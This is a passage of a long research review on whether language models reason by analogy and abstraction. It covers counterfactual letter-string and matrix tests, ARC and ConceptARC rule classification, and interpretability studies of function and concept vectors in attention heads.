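| Stories | Match comes second | 78 | not tested | 72 |
| Stories | Original wording | 78 | not tested | 86 |
| Stories | Paraphrased match | 70 | not tested | 72 |

GPT-4 scored nearly ten points higher than people on the standard matrices but almost thirty points lower once the blank moved, and its accuracy fell by 41% in relative terms. GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so misunderstanding the format doesn't explain the drop. GPT-3.5 located it in six of nine. The drop is likely because a model can fill a blank at the end by continuing the text, but has to use what comes afterwards to fill one in the middle.

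The order effect in the stories is also large. Lewis and Mitchell found a similar one in Webb and colleagues' GPT-4 data, where accuracy was 89% when the matching story came first and 61% when it came second. The paraphrasing result is much weaker evidence. GPT-4's correct answers fell from 31 to 26 out of 36, but people's scores also fell, and with only 18 stories the difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

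### Was the problem only counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued that the shuffled alphabets were a poor test of analogy because a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet. That takes exact counting, which language models were known to do badly, so a model might identify the analogy and still get the answer wrong.

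To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code, but did not tell it to do so or that the letters' positions in the shuffled alphabet mattered. In one problem, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver must change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4's code looked up v and m in the shuffled alphabet and returned positions 15 and 17, a step of two. GPT-4 then found f at position 6, moved two places on to t, and correctly answered k w b t.

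The journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), reports that GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems without code and did about as well as people when it could run code. When the researchers told the code-running version not to use code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code. GPT-4 did somewhat better when it reasoned in words before answering, but still worse than people. When asked how many places apart two letters were, it was right 10.8% of the time for steps between −2 and 2, worse than guessing among the five numbers.

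Webb and colleagues' data also count against the idea that GPT-4 had seen the answers. They got nearly the same results when GPT-4 used code on a new shuffled alphabet. Without code, a version of GPT-4 trained before Hodel and West published their problems did about as well as the later version.

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting argument. They replied that the solver only has to understand "next" and "previous" in the alphabet provided, and doesn't need to know, for example, that b is its sixth letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter-string puzzles for this reason. GPT-4 also seemed to have this understanding. When asked directly about an altered alphabet, it always gave the correct next letter, and it gave the correct previous letter at least 97% of the time.

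That seems to contradict the 10.8%, and part of the difference may come from the alphabets, since Lewis and Mitchell left some letters in their usual places. The tasks also differed, because Lewis and Mitchell named the relation and asked for a letter, while Webb's team named two letters and asked for the relation. Solving an analogy requires both skills, recognising that c to a is one step and then taking one step from a. GPT-4 could take the step but often couldn't recognise it. Webb's team call that a failure to count, an extra demand that interferes with solving the analogy. It could just as well be a failure to notice the relation, which is what an analogy test is supposed to measure. Neither team's data can show which description is right.

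The experiment with code was also small, at least in the 2024 version, which used 60 problems for each step size. Based on the error counts, GPT-4 with code solved 67% of the one-step problems and 50% of the two-step ones. On nine of the ten problems that asked it to extend a sequence by a two-letter step, it didn't use code to measure the step, assumed a step of one and got the answer wrong. That supports the counting explanation. But it also failed all 20 problems that asked it to correct a sequence, even though it could use code. In 16 of those 20, its answer followed another rule that fitted the example, so it may have failed partly because it chose different rules.

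Trouble with counting can't explain the results on matrices with a moved blank or the order effect in the stories, because neither task requires finding a position in an alphabet. Dependence on familiar symbols can't explain everything either, because the models' performance barely fell when symbols replaced digits. However, Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out the matrices in which digits go up or down, since symbols have no natural order. The models seem to have handled new symbols but struggled when they had to use a new order.

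GPT-4 went from about 22% to human level when it could run code. For predicting how a model will behave, that change matters more than whether counting is part of analogy. A score like this reflects both the model and its harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and context.

### Children, adults and models

Children provide a useful comparison because they make plenty of mistakes on ordinary letter strings. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave short puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. Each puzzle came in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of keyboard symbols that began * @ % !. The solver could see the whole list each time. Mean scores, in per cent, were:

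| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children on Latin letters but 19 points lower on symbols. A model's Latin score was also a poor predictor of how much it would lose. Llama scored 11 points higher than Claude on Latin letters but 19 points lower on symbols.

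Stevenson and colleagues then tested the rules separately. All four models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the order. On the symbol list, they had trouble with "previous" and "two places on". The matrices showed the same pattern, with new symbols doing little harm as long as order didn't matter. Missing knowledge can't fully explain this, because Claude 3.5 was good at naming neighbouring symbols in all three alphabets and its analogy score still fell by 22 points. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that models may lack a stable internal representation of "previous" and "next".

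The models also copied the literal change from the example in 5% to 21% of their answers, an error that adults and children never made.

However, the researchers capped each answer at ten tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the models had no room to work anything out first. Lewis and Mitchell also tested only immediate answers, because the original claim was about those. Neither study therefore predicts much about reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before replying.

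### Shuffled letters and newer models

Reasoning models do much better on shuffled letters, though not all of them do. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on the kind of problem GPT-4 had failed to solve, with 600 problems at each step size. Relative degradation is the drop from the one-step score to the two-step score.

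| Model | One-step (%) | Two-step (%) | Relative degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 | 1.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 | 49.7 |

People averaged 51.5% on the two-step problems in Webb and colleagues' experiment, and four of the five models now beat that. GPT-5.4 makes almost no errors. Time to think seems to help, since it scored only 89.3% on the one-step problems at its lowest effort setting. But the one-step scores could not have been used to predict how far apart Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3 would be on the two-step problems. The two models differ by less than six points on the one-step problems and by 33 points on the two-step ones.

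Models still do poorly when they have to correct a sequence. With two-letter steps, Kimi-K3 solved 48% of these problems, GLM-5.3 solved 7% and Qwen3.8-27B solved 3%. GPT-4 with code had failed on the same kind of problem, often because it found a different rule that also fitted. Long and colleagues didn't sort the errors by type, so the newer models may be failing for the same reason.

The high scores may partly reflect training on the test problems, because Long and colleagues reused a benchmark that has been public since 2024 at the latest. They also used only one shuffled alphabet and had no ordinary-alphabet condition, so we can't tell from their data how much of GLM-5.3's difficulty comes from the shuffling.

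No one appears to have published a test of 2025 or 2026 reasoning models on symbol alphabets, where the older models did worst. The results above for moved blanks, answer order and paraphrased stories come only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither those results nor the near-perfect score on shuffled letters shows whether newer models still have these problems.

### New cases of a solved ARC task

ARC tasks allow a similar test, because a solver who has the rule should be able to apply it to any grid the rule covers, and a program can generate as many of these grids as needed. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o each of the 400 ARC training tasks five times. It solved 83 at least once. For each of those 83, the researchers generated 100 new test grids with the same rule.

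GPT-4o scored below 10% on the new grids for 57.8% of the tasks it had solved. It reached 60% on only eight tasks, which had simple rules such as mirroring a pattern or swapping colours. It solved none of the new grids for the seventeen tasks that combined more than one kind of core knowledge, such as objects and counting.

These numbers probably exaggerate the effect of changing the grid. If GPT-4o had a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts, so quite a few of the 83 tasks may be ones it usually fails. The program that made the new grids also broadens some rules. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a task whose demonstrations are all three cells wide. For this task, the program produces grids of other widths under a broader rule that a solver would have little reason to infer. Lee and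 colleagues also did not test people on the new grids.

Newer models are still inconsistent. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on 1,600 newly generated, hand-checked tasks in the style of ConceptARC, each with ten test grids instead of the usual three. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the tasks. A model with that average would solve all ten in about 63% of tasks if success depended only on having the rule, and in about 1% if its result on each grid were independent, with the same odds every time. The actual figure lies between the two, which suggests that the models often have a rule that works on only some grids, or have the right rule but make mistakes applying it.

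Beger and colleagues tested stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and changed what the solver had to do with the rule. After seeing the demonstrations for an ARC-AGI-1 training task, a model had to do each of the following in a separate session:

- write a program that carries out the rule, which the researchers ran on hundreds of grids;
- judge which of five new examples follow the rule;
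- invent an example of its own;
- repair a faulty example;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

The three models named above solved 84% to 89% of the tasks in the usual format. The five models in the study passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks, a drop of 25 to 52 points per model. On one task, GPT-5.4 produced the correct grid but failed all five tests.

Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Chance also contributes, since GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Most models also ran at low effort. But the models frequently contradicted a rule they had just written out correctly as a program, which is harder to attribute to the scoring.

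The training tasks are public, and developers have trained some models on them, so Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new tasks. On these, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. How people would do is unknown, because the researchers checked only that at least one colleague could solve each new task in the usual format. They estimate that the new tasks are harder than ARC-AGI-1. On the public tasks, the model with the lowest ordinary score wasn't the one that passed all five tests least often, and models with similar ordinary scores differed in how often they passed all five. The ordinary ARC score was therefore an unreliable guide to which models could use the same rules in another way.

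## Do right answers come from the concepts the test was built around?

A model can solve a puzzle with a rule that the puzzle-maker never had in mind. Its performance, the observed score, then overstates its competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction famous. Performance can also understate competence. As *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* points out, someone whose view of a page is blocked can't read it but still knows how to read.

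### Picking the answer without looking at the puzzle

AI researchers found this problem in RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, each with eight answer options. The generating program made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong options might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of the options are large, most are black and most are triangles, so a solver can choose the large black triangle without looking at the matrix.

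Spratley, Ehinger and Miller (2023) write in *Unicode Analogies* that neural networks exploited biases in the answer options of matrix puzzles, and that the researchers who published the results hadn't noticed. A corrected dataset, I-RAVEN, balances the options so that the most common attributes no longer reveal the answer. Moskvichev and colleagues also mention earlier tests suggesting that programs that had beaten people on RAVEN hadn't learned concepts they could apply more widely.

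ARC puzzles have no answer options, so this shortcut can't arise. But a solver can instead base its rule on coincidences in the demonstrations.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for such rules in the reasoning models o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic). For all 480 test grids in ConceptARC, they asked each model for the finished grid and a rule in words. They presented the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each cell's colour. In some runs, the models could also write and run Python code.

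The human results came from the original ConceptARC study, in which people saw pictures. Only first attempts counted here, so the human score is lower than the 91% people reached with three attempts. The table shows the percentage of grids each solver got right, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
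| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

On text, o3 scored slightly higher than people did on pictures. Without Python, Claude would have scored higher on text (72.5%) if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes. A correct-intended rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the task's designers had in mind. A correct-unintended rule also fits the demonstrations but relies on something else. An incorrect rule doesn't fit them. One team member classified each rule and another reviewed it. When four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, each pair agreed on 85% of them on average.

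The next table gives the percentage of rules in each class for the text version with Python, with right and wrong grids listed separately.

| Solver | Grid | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Right | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| o3 | Wrong | 9.4 | 52.1 | 35.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemini | Right | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini | Wrong | 5.8 | 25.3 | 65.3 | 3.7 |
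| Claude | Right | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Claude | Wrong | 29.6 | 20.8 | 36.1 | 13.4 |
| People (images) | Right | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 28% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

Across all the test grids, right and wrong, o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule about 57% of the time, although o3's accuracy was 20 points higher. o3 was better at carrying out intended rules, and it also got more right answers from unintended ones. A smaller check without Python, with three runs on 48 test grids, gave a similar result. Accuracy ranged from 61% for Claude to 74% for o3, but all three models stated the intended rule between 56% and 60% of the time. The class of a model's rule stayed the same in all three runs for only about 55% of the grids, so a model that states an unintended rule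 for a grid won't necessarily do so again.

### One puzzle, two rules

In one ConceptARC task, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. One human participant and Claude both described the rule in roughly those words. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes from smallest to largest, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule fitted every demonstration, but Gemini's answer on the test grid was wrong. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, a rule that didn't fit the demonstrations.

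The following invented puzzle shows how Gemini's rule can fit a demonstration and then fail.

```
Demonstration              New grid     Remove top     Remove first two

and bottom     by size and colour

0 1 1 0      0 0 0 0       0 7 7 0      0 0 0 0        0 7 7 0
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
5 5 0 0  ->  5 5 0 0       3 3 0 0      3 3 0 0        0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
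0 0 2 2      0 0 0 0       0 0 4 4      0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
```

All the bars are the same size, so the colour numbers decide the order. In the demonstration, the bars with the two lowest numbers, 1 and 2, happen to be at the top and bottom, so both rules give the same answer. Only the colours differ in the new grid. The lowest numbers there are 3 and 4, so Gemini's rule removes the middle bar and keeps the top one. A change of size can cause the same failure. If the top bar in the demonstration were three cells long, Gemini's rule would remove the other two bars.

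With three equal bars in random colours, the rules agree only when the middle bar has the highest number, which happens a third of the time. So Gemini's rule would fit three demonstrations by luck in about one puzzle in 27. But a model that tries dozens of unrelated rules, each with similar odds, has a good chance of finding one that fits. Beger and colleagues suspect that models turn to elaborate rules when simpler ones have failed.

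More demonstrations would rule out more of these coincidences. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small neural network on their ConceptARC-style tasks. It solved 17.6% of the test grids with three examples per task and 77.4% with 24. They suggest that it learned partial rules or shortcuts from three examples, although extra examples help a network learn in other ways too.

On text, the models produced the right grid much less often when they stated an unintended rule. In the table above, o3 was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures are almost the same, and Claude's are 77% and 36%. Part of the gap may arise because tasks that prompt unintended rules are harder in general. Still, the unintended rules often failed on the next grid even though they had fitted all the demonstrations.

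Sometimes an unintended rule gets the test grids right too. In one task, the solver must find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells it fills divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around it. Other shapes hide part of the bottom one, so its density tends to be low. Claude's rule works on the demonstrations and all three test grids, but it could fail if a hollow frame lay on top of the stack. When the models were given tasks as text, 71% of their correct rules for the concept tested here were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across the 16 concepts. The overall score doesn't show that the models were weak on this concept in particular.

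### Right rule, wrong grid

Accuracy on images has the opposite problem. This table compares how often models gave the right grid with how often they gave the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. The models could use Python in all the runs.

| Model | Format | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6 | 57.3 |
| o3 | Images | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini | Text | 60.4 | 46.0 |
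| Gemini | Images | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude | Text | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Claude | Images | 6.9 | 14.4 |

On images, every model stated the intended rule more often than it produced the right grid. o3's accuracy was 46 points lower on images than on text, but the rate at which it stated the intended rule was only 17 points lower. On text, o3 and Gemini produced the right grid more often than they stated the intended rule, but Claude did not. By this measure, text scores overstate competence for two of the three models.

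The models often misjudged the size of a grid in a picture, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. These errors appeared in 49% of o3's answers on images, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Python probably helped o3 because it let the model read the grid with image-processing software. The amount of the grid that has to be copied may also affect accuracy, even when the grid is given as text. On "count" tasks, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. On "clean up" tasks, where the solver has to reproduce most of the original grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%.

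*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Chaz Firestone's argument that differences in how people and machines take a test can hide what they can do, and Hu and Frank's finding that extra task demands can mask a model's abilities.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning. A model first described each picture in words without access to the others, so the descriptions couldn't reveal the rule. It then used the descriptions to help solve the puzzle, which raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, a set of small ARC-style puzzles. On a test of cause and effect, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 improved from 22% to 35% with its own descriptions and to 83% with GPT-4o's.

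Wang and colleagues attributed 39 of 44 errors in a sample of GPT-4o's ordinary Mini-ARC answers to perception. But they counted only the earliest error in each answer, so a misread picture could hide a later reasoning mistake. When GPT-4o had the descriptions, perception errors fell to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13.

Perception may not be a separate step from higher-level thinking, and Spratley and colleagues share Hofstadter's doubts about splitting the two. Deciding which cells belong together as an object is part of finding the abstraction, so a model that misses an object has failed at abstraction as well as perception. Getting the grid's width wrong is more clearly a reading error.

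Which measure is more useful depends on what is being forecast. A company that wants a model to work directly from pictures should care about the low accuracy, whatever its cause. If the company can supply the same information as text, the model may do much better, judging by the share of its rules that were the intended ones.

### How much can a stated rule show?

The rule a model gives may not be the one that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, even when the grid was wrong. The rule and grid matched in 92% to 98% of the cases they could assess, depending on the model and format. But a model can pass this check while giving a different rule from the one it used. In the demonstration with the three bars, for example, it could sort by colour number but output a rule about removing the top and bottom objects.

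Models can also state a rule correctly without applying it consistently, as Beger and colleagues found in *PotARCin*. When a model had written a correct program for a public ARC task but made a mistake in another exercise on the same rule, the mistake agreed with its program only 21% of the time. Those exercises took place in separate sessions. The ConceptARC models gave the rule and the grid together, so their rules may be more reliable, but those rules are still better evidence of what a model can describe than of how it found its answer.

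Rules written in words can also be hard to classify. *ARCANA* (2026), a paper on another abstraction benchmark, notes that these rules are often ambiguous or contradict themselves, so its solver writes rules as code.

The ConceptARC team emphasise that an unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one. In a task on "inside and outside", Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers classified this as unintended because it relies on neighbouring cells instead of the idea of a container. Yet "connected to the edge" is a reasonable definition of "outside", and it would work for containers of many shapes. A rule based on colour numbers would fail if the colours changed. Both rules count as unintended, so the 21% of o3's right answers that came from unintended rules can't be read as the share that would fail under a distribution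 shift.

People take shortcuts too. According to *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), people's mistakes on ARC puzzles often come from plausible ideas about the rule. The human data in the ConceptARC comparison are also incomplete. Moskvichev and colleagues asked people for a rule only after a right answer, and 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were counted as unintended or incorrect, the share of such rules among people would rise from 7% to 26%, about the same as for o3. That assumption is extreme, since someone who skipped the question may have understood the puzzle. The original study also excluded 55 of its 482 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations, which may make people in general look more articulate than they are.

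The difference in format is harder to dismiss, because people saw coloured shapes while the models read digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would also start using colour numbers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models are more prone to shortcuts than people under the same conditions. But it shows that a high score on the text version, the usual way to test models on ARC, can include many answers that don't depend on the intended concept.

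### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the rule classification with models released in 2026. The ConceptARC team did run a small test on GPT-5.2, which is newer than the three models in their main study, to see whether it depended on the digits in the puzzle grids. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as ! or ?, which leaves the puzzle itself unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 (a relative drop of 18%) and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2 (a relative drop of 34%). The researchers think training on ARC tasks had made the model too dependent on digits. It may have used shortcuts based on the numbers, or it may have had less practice reading grids of symbols.

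The *PotARCin* study offers another partial substitute, because writing a program forces a model to commit to one exact rule. On 50 new tasks, three leading models produced the right grid much more often than a correct program:

| Model | Right grid (%) | Correct program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 14 |

Some of the gap arises because the program had to work on many grids, while the ordinary answer had to be right for only one. Across all five models in the study, about 85% of the failed programs ran but returned a wrong grid, so bad code was rarely the main problem. A failed program might contain an unintended rule or a slightly faulty version of the intended one, and the scores don't show which.

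The same models had trouble rejecting near misses. When they judged whether an example followed a new task's rule, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong examples that people had made, and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 65%. GPT-5.4 accepted none of the 64 wrong examples that came from deliberately damaged programs. People's mistakes are harder to spot because they often follow a related but different rule. Some may fit another rule that the demonstrations allow. A model that accepts such an example hasn't settled on the rule that the task's author intended, though it may have read the demonstrations correctly.

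## Do models hold abstract concepts internally, and do those drive their answers?

The rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer, so some researchers examine the model's internal calculations. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, they can record the intermediate numbers as it answers a question, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. They want to know whether the model represents a concept such as "antonym" the same way however the question is asked, and whether that representation produces the answer.

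### Heads, examples and patching

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through dozens of layers, each of which adds something to them. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. Attention heads, small components within each layer, move most of the information between positions. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 5,120 attention heads.

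In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will probably continue with "dirty". ARC and letter-string puzzles depend on the same ability, because their demonstrations are part of the prompt.

Activation patching finds the heads that matter for this. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) explains it with the antonym prompt above and a corrupted version, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". The corrupted pairs have no consistent relation, so they give little indication that the answer is "dirty". The researchers save a head's output from the clean prompt and paste it into the model as it processes the corrupted one. If "dirty" becomes more likely, that head was carrying information about the task.

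### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used patching to score every head in several open models. They averaged each head's output over many clean prompts for a task and pasted the average into corrupted prompts for the same task. The score is the average indirect effect, or AIE:

```
effect on one prompt = P(right answer | clean average pasted in)
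                       − P(right answer | nothing pasted in)

AIE(head) = average effect over all tasks and corrupted prompts
```

If pasting raises the probability of "dirty" from 5% to 25%, the effect on that prompt is 0.20. Most heads score close to zero, and a few score much higher. A task's function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top heads for that task.

A function vector can make a model do a task without any examples. On six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities, GPT-J answered 5.5% of questions correctly when it was given only the query word, and 57.5% when researchers added the function vector. Llama 2 70B went from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the models could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word x, it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym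 of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. The heads also seem to be necessary, since *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that in-context learning collapses when researchers erase the heads' outputs.

This looks like an abstract concept that works in new settings, but Todd and colleagues took their vectors from one kind of prompt, in which the model sees one word and writes another.

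### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues took vectors from more varied prompts. The prompts covered seven relations (antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural), each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French), and multiple choice in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination, or 1,050 in total. The models were Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion.

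They looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format, using representational similarity analysis, or RSA, a method from neuroscience. For every pair of prompts, they measured how similar the head's two outputs were. They then checked whether the pairs that shared a concept were the most similar ones:

```
Concept-RSA(head) = ρ(S, D)

S = similarity of the head's outputs, for each pair of prompts
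D = 1 if the two prompts share a concept, 0 if not
ρ = Spearman's rank correlation
```

Here is an invented example with four prompts and two heads.

| Pair of prompts | D | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Plural open, plural multiple choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
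| Antonym open, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Plural open, antonym multiple choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Head 1 responds mainly to the concept and scores 0.83, the maximum for a set this small. Head 2 responds mainly to the format and scores 0. Adding up the outputs of the heads with the highest Concept-RSA gives a concept vector. This differs from a function vector, which is built from the outputs of heads that change the answer, whether or not they respond to the concept.

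The two rankings hardly agree, which suggests that the same heads don't do both jobs. This table shows how many heads appear in both lists.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the 100 heads that most affect the answer and the 100 that best track the concept have 28 in common. Two unrelated lists of 100 would share about ten, since the model has 1,024 heads, so the two groups partly overlap. But the heads with the strongest effects on the answer are not the ones that best track the concept.

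Function vectors also grouped by question format, while concept vectors grouped by meaning, with some trace of the format remaining. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same question type were very similar even when the concepts differed (0.90 on average, where 1 means the same direction). Function vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. They still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answer was a word instead of a letter, so the use of letter answers doesn't explain the result.

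### What happens to "salty"

To see what each vector does, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed two tasks. The prompts contained three pairs of English antonyms, two English words with their French translations, and then a new word, here "salty". Without an added vector, the model gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French *salé*, and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector taken from separate prompts in one of the three formats. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

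| Vector | Source of the antonym vector | Largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Function | English | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 |
| Function | French | su +31, dou +27, frais +5 |
| Function | Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 |
| Concept | English | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| Concept | French | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
| Concept | Multiple choice | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

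The function vector from French prompts promotes "su" and "dou", the beginnings of the French antonyms *sucré* and *doux*. The one from multiple-choice prompts promotes the bracket that comes before an answer letter. But all three concept vectors promote "sweet".

Across the other relations and models, function vectors usually had a larger effect than concept vectors when the prompts they came from had the same format as the new prompt, but they often lost much of that effect when the format differed. Concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on their source prompts. They also adapted to the language of the new prompt. When the mixed prompt was in Spanish, concept vectors taken from English antonyms raised the probability of the Spanish antonym, not the English one.

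The contrast is clearest in this example, partly because the researchers had used antonym prompts to choose how strongly to apply the vectors and how many heads to include. An earlier study of the same kind, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found that antonym vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect, whether they were function or concept vectors. It is therefore less certain that concept vectors are consistent across question types than across languages.

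### Do concept vectors produce the answers?

Concept vectors can't start a task on their own. In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 70B answered prompts without examples correctly about 58% of the time when a function vector was added, compared with 2% for a concept vector. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors set up a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one already in the prompt.

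Patching within a single format might favour heads tied to that format, so the researchers also pasted head outputs from one format into corrupted prompts of another. The top five heads still included function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. But this check also complicates the idea that function vectors are specific to a format. When they pasted outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 23 percentage points. Something in that head's output must carry over between formats, even though the complete vectors look unrelated. In the opposite direction, the best head added only 2 points, so this test provides little evidence about what drives multiple-choice answers.

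A head with a low average effect may still strongly affect answers on individual tasks. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three small Pythia models and found that some candidate heads support the right answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The same head can suppress the right answer in one task and support it in another, so its effects may cancel out in the average.

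Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations of how the concept heads and function heads are related. The concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function heads, which carry out the task. In that case, a stable concept could help the model when the format changes. Alternatively, the concept heads may be a backup that the model seldom uses. A model could then represent "antonym" perfectly and still fail in a new format, because the heads that produce its answer depend on the format. The experiments don't yet favour either explanation.

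The 2025 study does show that representing the right concept isn't enough to produce the right answer. On open-ended questions, the concept vectors often grouped with the right concept even when the model answered incorrectly. For example, the model may have recognised that the task was to find an antonym but picked the wrong word.

### "Previous" and "next"

The 2025 study also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next", the relations that letter-string puzzles depend on. It used three kinds of question for each. In one, the model continued a familiar list, for example from Monday to Tuesday. In the other two, it received a row of dots, letters or words with a star among them and had to name the nearest letter or word before or after the star.

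No head in Llama 3.1 70B represented these concepts consistently. The highest Concept-RSA score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for verbal concepts such as "antonym". Yet the model answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the star questions correctly. It seems to have handled "the day after Monday" and "the word after the star" as separate tasks. This fits what Stevenson and colleagues suggested from their experiments with children, that models lack a stable representation of "previous" and "next".

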